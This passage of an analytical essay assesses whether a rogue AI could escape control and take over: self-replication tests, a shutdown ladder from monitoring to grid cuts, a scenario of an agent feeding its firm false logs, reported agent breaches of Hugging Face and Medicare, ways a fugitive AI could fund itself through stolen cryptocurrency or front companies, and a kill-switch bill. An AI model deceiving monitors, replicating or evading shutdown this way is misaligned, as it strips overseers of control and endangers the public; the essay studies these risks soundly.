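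*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports divided views among security experts. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel argues that swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising just a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, also a security company, considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She would first like to know what "take over" means in practice.

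Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objects that an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, because the hijacked devices do the computing. If an AI swarm uses a company's model, the company can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the computing.

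How much hardware limits such an AI depends on where its reasoning takes place. If every hijacked machine had to run its own copy of a leading model, the AI could use only the small minority of computers with enough accelerators. But a few copies on a few servers might direct a much larger number of hijacked devices running ordinary software, and then only those servers would need accelerators. Finding and shutting down the servers would stop the planning, although the hijacked devices might continue with their last instructions.

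The fact that home computers cannot hold a large model is therefore not enough to refute Amodei's forecast. But the forecast still lacks an explanation of how a swarm would get into so many different networks and stay there while their owners tried to remove it. Critics have also questioned his motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accusing Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. That accusation is less persuasive because Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, agreed that the industry should slow down, though he did not endorse the forecast.

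In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil accepts the danger to the internet but not the danger to humanity. She points out that most disaster scenarios begin with obedient agents to which people comfortably hand over money, power grids and weapons, while real agents make mistakes and keep breaking into things. That is a reasonable point about present agents, though each embarrassing failure also gives developers a reason to make the next agents look more dependable.

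### What tests of self-replication have found

Thickstun told Ortutay that he would find a takeover of the internet more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had already tested models for some of the necessary skills using RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The first five models tested did well on many tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up a copy that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

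Success rates on simplified self-replication tasks rose from about 5% for 2023 models to about 60% for the best 2025 models, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But these tests measured what models could do when instructed. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

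UK AISI explains that RepliBench tests the parts of the process separately, often with simulated versions of outside services, so a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of escapes would succeed. A model that fails a necessary part probably cannot replicate, but one that passes every part might still fail to put them together. A model could also have a high average score and still fail at one necessary part. For example, it might pass every task in three of the four areas but lose each copy within a day because it could not keep a server running.

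METR used a different method and reached a similar judgement in August 2025, when it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to replicate outside human control. Both results are old for this field. The models that broke into Hugging Face were a year newer than GPT-5, and they showed more skill at getting into real systems than RepliBench could measure with simulated ones. The leading models of late 2026 may now be able to replicate, but skill at breaking in doesn't show that they can complete the whole process.

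Even a model that could copy itself would need to do so faster than people removed the copies. Suppose a copy lasts 30 days on average before the owner of its server finds it. If it needs 40 days to establish another copy, each one leaves 0.75 successors on average, and the population dies out. If it needs only 20 days, each leaves 1.5, and a single copy grows to about 58 after ten generations, provided enough hardware is still available. Identity checks on customers who rent accelerators would slow copying, and closer monitoring would shorten each copy's life. A company that found one copy could also tell other hosting companies what to look for, and they might then remove several copies in the same week.

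## Whether governments could shut it down

A hosting company that finds a rogue AI on one of its servers can delete it, but the company may not look, or may not want to lose a paying customer. A government can order the company to act, send the police, or tell the power company to disconnect the building, which stops the server. These orders go to people, so they don't depend on the AI obeying the government.

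*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examined how American officials would stop an escaped AI by cutting its power. It concluded that if the United States decided to do this tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

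The white paper sets out six responses to an out-of-control AI. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most damaging and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and access keys | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no person knows about |
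| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
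| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent on leased servers. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangements, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

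An AI agent could be hard to shut down without being superintelligent or stealing its own weights if a firm had already installed them on hardware outside the developer's control. If the agent then attacked hospitals, they would know they were under attack but not which building the attack came from. The developer would know the model but couldn't access the machines. The building's owner could access them, but would see only a customer who paid on time. A judge could order the owner to shut the machines down, but someone would first have to put these facts together.

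Officials would turn to the power grid only if the earlier steps had failed. The paper gives four ways that could happen: the developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to, the AI might have turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile AI would try to bring these about together, by deceiving or threatening the people who would give the order. If the four failures were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But if one set of false logs could cause all four, that chance would be about as high as the chance that nobody noticed the false logs.

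### Why cutting the power might not stop it

Data centres have batteries and generators because their customers pay for uninterrupted service. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two, so the AI would have that long to act after the utility disconnected the building.

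Governments would face a legal problem before the physical one of cutting the power. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules of the American grid were not written for cases where officials must urgently disconnect an industrial site, or where computers in one building endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime, which takes only minutes over a fast data-centre link.

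The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, and in 2026 it used them on data centres. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that during that summer's heat waves, the Energy Department allowed grid operators to tell large users to switch to their own generators. Earlier orders had generally let power stations run as much as they could. Officials can take a data centre off the grid in some emergencies, but these orders move its computers onto backup power, which someone trying to stop an AI would want to prevent.

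A power cut would work much better if officials cut the network connections first, so that the AI couldn't send its weights elsewhere before the generators ran out of fuel. With a warrant and a technician's help, police could cut both the network and the power from inside the building, without involving the utility. Colgan and colleagues also think that if companies refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback.

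The analysis covers only American law. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so its law matters more than any other country's, but a rogue AI would need only a few suitable machines elsewhere. Even within the United States, the places that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one.

Colgan and colleagues also say that shutting down an AI is unlikely to work if it can restart on other computers before people detect it and issue an order, and that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. That may be true of an agent's ordinary software and notes, but a leading model itself can't run on most devices because it needs a server with several accelerators.

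The number of copies matters as much as their speed. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping every copy is only 35% if there are ten (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% if there are fifty. They could still win by removing copies faster than the remaining ones made more, but that would take weeks or months.

### The order that took two models offline

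The United States has already forced a company to withdraw leading models in less than a day. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the order arrived in the afternoon, and the company announced by that night that both models were offline. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

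Anthropic complied with the order, though it objected that the government had not specified its security concerns. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not made the order public. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026).

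Officials therefore completed the third step on the Brown ladder in hours, without a judge or a new law. The episode also weakens the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Can we just pull the plug?* that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Their claim is stronger for companies that nobody has ordered to stop. OpenAI's staff, for example, let a test continue after an alarm in June, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

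But the government was dealing with a company that had offices, bank accounts and a lot to lose, and that still controlled the models. As Anthropic described it, the order restricted who could use the models but did not require the company to stop running them itself. If a copy had already been running on someone else's server, the order would not have affected it.

### Finding out that there is something to stop

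Officials cannot shut down an AI they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

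A delay of about three months would defeat almost any emergency shutdown plan. Most governments could also do little alone. Australia, for example, could close its own portal, but if the model was running in another country, Australian officials would have to ask OpenAI or a foreign government to stop it.

Officials might also know about an attack but not who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on this problem called "Robot Insurgency". RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with different groups. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The participants played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

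In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

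The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They did not believe the United States could mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

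Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack and said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They suggested responses ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for measures that would have to be in place beforehand, such as a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, backups for critical infrastructure, and a way to shut down selected machines. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might have no reliable way to coordinate a response.

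A wrong guess about who was attacking in the first week could therefore ruin the response in the second. If the United States had already sent its navy toward Taiwan, China would be much less likely to help with its networks. A rogue AI would have good reason to make its attacks look like the work of a foreign state. The players could only partly protect themselves against this deception, by taking measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

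Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the game. This is partly because Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the agents would spread almost everywhere. Four short games are also better evidence of what officials would ask for than of whether they would win. The games were too easy in one respect, because the players received a firm answer about the attacker after a week. Real investigators might need much longer, although after the incidents of 2026 they would probably suspect an AI sooner.

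### Measures with worldwide reach

If a rogue AI had spread across many countries, closing one data centre would not stop it. Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, looked for measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that would have global effects. He examined three: electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and software built to fight the AI.

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is weak over most of that area. It exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The number of detonations needed is therefore

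detonations = area to cover ÷ 100,000 square kilometres.

If each detonation covers about 100,000 square kilometres, covering the 8 million or so square kilometres of the contiguous United States would take about 80. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering just a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150.

Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and the materials and designs used for large computing centres may shield their contents well. The pulse could do more harm to the electrical grid, but that would hurt the people fighting the AI as well as the AI itself, and an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover first. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer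 concludes that the method may not be viable, and thinks officials would do better to cut the power to the AI's hardware if they knew where it was.

A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but it would be very hard to carry out because the internet has no central switch. To stop traffic through the routing system, the US government would need simultaneous control of nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, and most of them are probably based abroad. Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be easier. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all of those servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail within a day. But an AI could do without domain names by keeping a list of the numerical addresses.

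Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, along with satellites and private links. Governments could disrupt most traffic by disabling the busiest exchanges and cables, but Vermeer expects the remaining traffic to take other routes.

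Slower traffic might still help more than he suggests. Large models have such big files that a badly damaged network could stop them from spreading, even if they could still exchange short messages. Existing copies would keep running, though, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet while hospitals, banks and food suppliers also tried to manage without it.

The software tools are the most speculative of the three. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Its makers would want to include a way to turn it off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use that first. The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent, which might make it hard to control. Its one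 large advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures. He suggests that governments might use them first, then restrict the internet, and keep the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But he does not expect any existing method to be reliable, and he concludes that countries should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising.

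Vermeer is pessimistic about fighting a very advanced AI that no longer needs people to maintain it. An AI that had rented a few dozen servers would be far easier to fight. Vermeer deliberately left local measures out of his study, so its results are not evidence against using them early.

### Whether legal obstacles would vanish in an emergency

Some people will find the Brown paper's concern with legal authority unrealistic. They would say that if an AI were shutting down hospitals, the president would order its power cut off and leave the legal questions for later.

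Recent history gives them some support. The June directive to Anthropic used export controls in a new way. *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the Energy Department used its emergency powers in 2025 to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan running. State and federal regulators had already determined that the area did not need the plant. Officials willing to declare an emergency to keep that plant running would probably be willing to declare one over a dangerous AI.

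Colgan and colleagues largely accept this for the worst cases, saying that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilisation were threatened. Their argument concerns a moderately dangerous AI, like the one on the leased servers, whose attacks look at first like ordinary crime. Few officials would break the law to stop attackers who might turn out to be human extortionists.

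Even if officials ignored the law, they would still have to find the building the AI was in and stop the generators, and American officials would have no authority over a data centre in another country. They would also need people to carry out the order. A utility engineer told by telephone to black out a building full of other companies' computers would be right to ask for proof, especially if the suspected AI could imitate voices. A procedure agreed beforehand would save time because she would know whose orders to accept and how to check them.

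The law therefore matters most when a shutdown has the best chance of success. While an AI has only a few copies in known places, police could stop it easily, but it may have done too little harm to justify extraordinary action. By the time the emergency is obvious enough for governments to override the law, the AI may have spread too widely for any single order to stop it. If people depend on it by then, officials will have another reason to hesitate. A government that relies on improvising is likely to act late, although the Brown paper does not show that governments are helpless.

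### Proposals for a power to shut AI down

In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu argues that Washington had to improvise when it issued the June directive, using a trade instrument that offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers around the world. In July he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives.

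The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after certain incidents, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The incidents include unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include events that might come before any damage, such as an AI hiding its actions from a monitor, sabotaging a shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

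A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Officials would not need a judge's permission first, which would remove much of the delay that worries Colgan and colleagues.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days. A company that earned $40 billion a year would take in about $110 million a day, and might pay the fine while it fought the order. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would bring back some of the delay.

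The bill's definitions leave larger gaps. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and have used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. The mid-sized firm in the Brown example would probably earn too little. The model's developer might well earn enough, but it could not carry out the order because it does not control the firm's agent. The Secretary could update these definitions by rule, and would have to consider how companies release their weights when doing so.

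The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could exclude the breach of Hugging Face, which DW describes as the event that prompted calls for a kill switch, because the agents were taking a structured test when they broke in. The Secretary might reasonably argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers. It would be safer to settle this in the bill than to argue about it during an attack.

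Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism only partly applies to the Lieu and Moran bill, which requires companies to keep a working means of shutdown and lets inspectors check that they have obeyed an order. But the bill barely addresses data centre landlords, network companies and utilities, which would have to act if the developer could not.

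Companies are also working on faster methods. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face breach and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown would avoid the delay while staff decide whether an alarm is serious, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, a company with ten million runs a day would needlessly stop ten of them, which would hardly matter. A system that could withdraw an entire model from hospitals and banks would have to be far more accurate.

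An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opposes compulsory kill switches. One serious danger is that a hostile government or a rogue AI could gain control of the switch and turn off the models that defenders were using to protect their networks. Designers could reduce that risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown in person, though this would slow the shutdown.

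Governments can also punish companies after an attack. Lecher (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit* that California is suing OpenAI over a hack by one of its agents. A lawsuit cannot stop an attack, but it gives developers a reason to prevent future ones.

Fines, lawsuits and shutdown orders all work by pressuring a company that has something to lose. If a rogue copy of the AI rented its own server, no such company would be operating it. Officials could still pressure the hosting provider or the person who signed the rental contract, if they could find either.

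## Whether it could obtain money and human help without legal standing

An AI cannot sign a rental contract or pay the monthly bill in its own name, because the law treats it as somebody's property, like any other software. Its owner is entitled to whatever it earns, and it cannot sue a customer who cheats it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) calls this position a "state of nature", because the AI has neither legal rights nor legal duties.

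A rogue AI would have to manage without legally protected property, bank accounts, enforceable contracts, licences, or helpers who could work for it openly. Criminals manage without most of these, so their experience gives some idea of how far an AI could get.

### Substitutes for what the law supplies

Cryptocurrency is probably the best of the substitutes. Anyone who knows a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, and the network does not check whether the user is a person. The OpenAI model that found a wallet during a test in June spent money from it without difficulty.

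But the AI's only protection would be keeping the key secret. If a thief copied the key, the AI could not call the police. Any copy of the AI that knew the key could also spend the money, including a copy that had turned against the others. Most cryptocurrencies keep public records of every payment, so investigators can follow stolen coins for years, and the companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them. Landlords and power companies mostly want ordinary money. To get it, the AI would eventually need a bank or an exchange, and most of these must verify their customers' identities.

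A front company could pass that check. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies can own buildings, make contracts and sue, even though they are not human. But somebody has to register the company and deal with the tax office. On paper the company would belong to that person, who could empty its account and leave the AI with no legal way to recover the money. The AI might threaten to expose the theft, but it would then risk exposing itself.

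Contracts are harder to replace. Without a court to enforce a deal, whoever receives their side of it first is better off not doing their part. Two strangers can avoid this problem by exchanging goods and money at the same moment, but nobody can deliver a year's electricity all at once. Criminals regularly face the same problem. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare reportedly paid a $22 million ransom to a gang of extortionists, which then vanished without paying the hacker who had carried out the attack. The hacker could not sue and complained on a criminal forum instead.

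An AI could threaten people who cheated it. A threat works only if the victim believes that the AI can carry it out and will leave them alone if they obey. When British police took over the computers of the LockBit ransomware gang in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. Ransom payments worldwide fell by about a third that year, from $1.25 billion to a little over $800 million, partly because more victims refused to pay. Each threat also gives another person a reason to go to the police.

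Insecure property also drives away honest business. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition could seize everything a merchant owned. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. A supplier who suspected that a customer was a rogue AI would worry similarly about the police, and would probably want a high price and payment in advance.

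Some goods that require a licence can be smuggled instead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 despite American export controls. The buyers there already had buildings, grid connections and a government that showed little urgency about stopping them. An AI could perhaps buy smuggled chips too, but it could not get a 100-megawatt power connection that way. It would need a utility's approval, or control of a company that already had such a connection.

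### What defying states has earned

North Korea is the world's most successful cryptocurrency thief. It has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026 alone, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Most of the 2026 money came from a single theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, which the Israeli news site ynet's *בלי משרד, דובר או אתר* (2026) calls the largest digital robbery in history. In 2025, North Korea took about $2 billion, roughly 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide, according to Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025). Researchers said in EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) that AI may already be helping the thieves choose their targets.

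Even North Korea's hackers, the most practised cryptocurrency thieves, rely on people to turn what they steal into money they can spend. They pass the stolen funds through thousands of temporary wallets and convert them to Bitcoin, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers* (2026). The funds can then move through organised crime networks, human go-betweens and cash, as an expert explains in NK Pro's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026).

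The Sinaloa cartel, one of Mexico's largest drug-trafficking organisations, earns money on a similar scale. The journalist Patrick Radden Keefe estimated in 2012 that it took in about $3 billion a year. In 2019 an American court sentenced its former leader, Joaquín Guzmán, to life in prison and ordered him to forfeit $12.6 billion, the amount prosecutors estimated his drugs had sold for over about 25 years.

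| Income or cost | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, 2025 | $2 billion |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, 2026 | $7.4 billion |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 | $12.8 billion |
| Sinaloa cartel's revenue in a year (2012 estimate) | $3 billion |
| Renting one server with eight accelerators for a year, at $3 an hour each | $210,000 |
| Building one leading chip factory | $20 to $30 billion |
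| Building a one-gigawatt AI data centre, chips included (2025 estimates) | $35 to $60 billion |

A rogue AI whose only goal was to keep running would need very little of this money, since one rented server could hold a copy of a large model. If investigators froze half of the Binance money and the launderers kept a third of the rest, the thieves would still have about $2.1 billion, enough to rent 10,000 such servers for a year. Hosting companies would surely notice an anonymous customer renting 10,000 servers, but they might not notice one renting five. At that smaller scale, money is not much of an obstacle for an AI that can steal as well as North Korea can.

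An AI would need far more money to become independent of other companies' chip factories. Everything North Korea has stolen since 2017 would not pay for one leading-edge factory, which would still need suppliers, engineers, and customers for its spare output. The factory would also take several years to build at a fixed site, and the planning application would name its owner.

Stealing more might not solve the problem, because cryptocurrency is valuable only while other people trust it. If a thief took half the world's coins, hardly anybody would still want them.

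### Why none of them came to rule

According to ynet, North Korea stole this money to pay for weapons and missiles. The money has helped arm the country so well that others are very reluctant to attack it. The thefts of 2026 equal about a quarter of the country's annual income, which South Korea's central bank puts at roughly $30 billion. Yet *How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers* (Yeung, 2026) still describes North Korea as one of the poorest countries on earth. It can't spend stolen money freely, partly because of sanctions, and $7.4 billion is less than 1% of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year.

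The hackers also have the backing of their own government, which a rogue AI would lack. They work in a country with an army and nuclear weapons, where foreign police cannot arrest them. An AI would have to find a state willing to shelter it, and would then depend on that state.

The Sinaloa cartel has no state, but it has temporarily defeated a state's law enforcement. In October 2019, Mexican soldiers captured Guzmán's son Ovidio in the city of Culiacán. Gunmen blocked the roads and set vehicles on fire, and the government released him within hours. The army caught him again in January 2023, and Mexico extradited him to the United States that September.

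The cartel had little reason to replace the government. It needed ports, roads, banks and customers with wages, and it would have gained nothing from running the schools. Bribing officials was much cheaper than doing their jobs. An AI that lived off theft and fraud would also have little reason to replace the government, since it could only steal from an economy that people kept going.

Criminal organisations also tend to split over internal disputes. In July 2024 another of Guzmán's sons delivered Ismael Zambada, who had helped to found the cartel, to the American authorities. Within two months their factions were at war. Cartel partners can't settle their disputes in court as partners in an ordinary company can, and they often turn to violence. Copies of a single AI model might trust one another more than a drug lord's heirs do, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also very similar,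 and a few of them still refused to take part.

An AI could have advantages that neither group has, such as running many copies of itself and working without sleep or pay, so it might steal more and hide better. These advantages would not give it territory or make stolen money easier to spend on large, visible things.

### The argument for giving AIs rights

Salib and Goldstein think that leaving capable AIs outside the law would make conflict with them more likely. They compare the situation to a game between people and AIs, in which each side can either ignore the other or attack it by trying to disable it for good. Shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals counts as an attack. Each cell below gives the payoff to people first and to the AIs second. The numbers are only illustrative.

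| | AIs ignore people | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore AIs | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000 and 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

If the AIs ignore people, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. People therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do, and the AIs can reason in the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had left the other alone.

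Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down and have nothing more to lose. A peace treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court in which to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue for damage, so that nobody could extort work from it by threatening to destroy it. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

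Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious violence today in places where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, so trade does not always prevent conflict.

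The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein mention this in a footnote, and say that discounting the future would generally only mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ *d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that discounts the future more steeply would do better to attack, however long the trading could last.

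The same calculation applies if the AI values future gains as much as present ones but may not survive to receive them. It would need to expect to survive for more than four and a half years on average, and developers replace their models much more often than that. But trade is more likely to deter an attack if the attack would probably fail. If attacking were worth only 500 to the AI, 167 trades would be enough to outweigh it.

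Even if AIs had rights, they and humans would have to trust each other. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so a side that expects war should start one. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, cooperating is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will also cooperate is above 50%. If trade is worth 14,000, a chance of just over 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think people could show that they meant to cooperate by passing laws to protect AIs' contracts.

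### When an AI no longer needs to trade

The most serious objection is that the argument fails once people have nothing an AI wants. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think it might be a long time before people have nothing to offer, even if AIs become better than people at everything. A tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour might need half an hour to do her own tax return, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. An AI might likewise pay people to look after its servers so it could use its computing power for something it valued more.

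An AI gains by hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and let them "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. Robots that needed less energy than a human worker would therefore weaken the case for peace, and people are already trying hard to build them.

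The terms of peace might also get steadily worse for people long before peace ended. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war, and people only 8%. Both sides could still do better by settling, but people might have to accept as little as 9%.

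Rights could help an AI reach that point, since it could save its earnings and buy more power. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on not using the money to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves or to keep secrets. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI without them would have a strong reason to attack at once. That conclusion follows if humans and AIs start out in a prisoner's dilemma. If most AIs would have obeyed anyway, giving them property adds more risk than it removes.

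The proposal would be of little use to an AI that was already on the run, since it could hardly ask a court to enforce its contracts. It could only give other AIs a reason not to join the fugitive AI. The proposal fits well with the nullification rules that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, although those rules would have little effect on an AI that has no contracts to lose.

### How persuasive AI is

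An AI without legal standing would have to get people to help it by paying, deceiving or persuading them, and AI systems are already very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and the debaters were still less persuasive after the same AI coached them.

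In another experiment, the AI and professional canvassers each tried to raise money for Save the Children from people who could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

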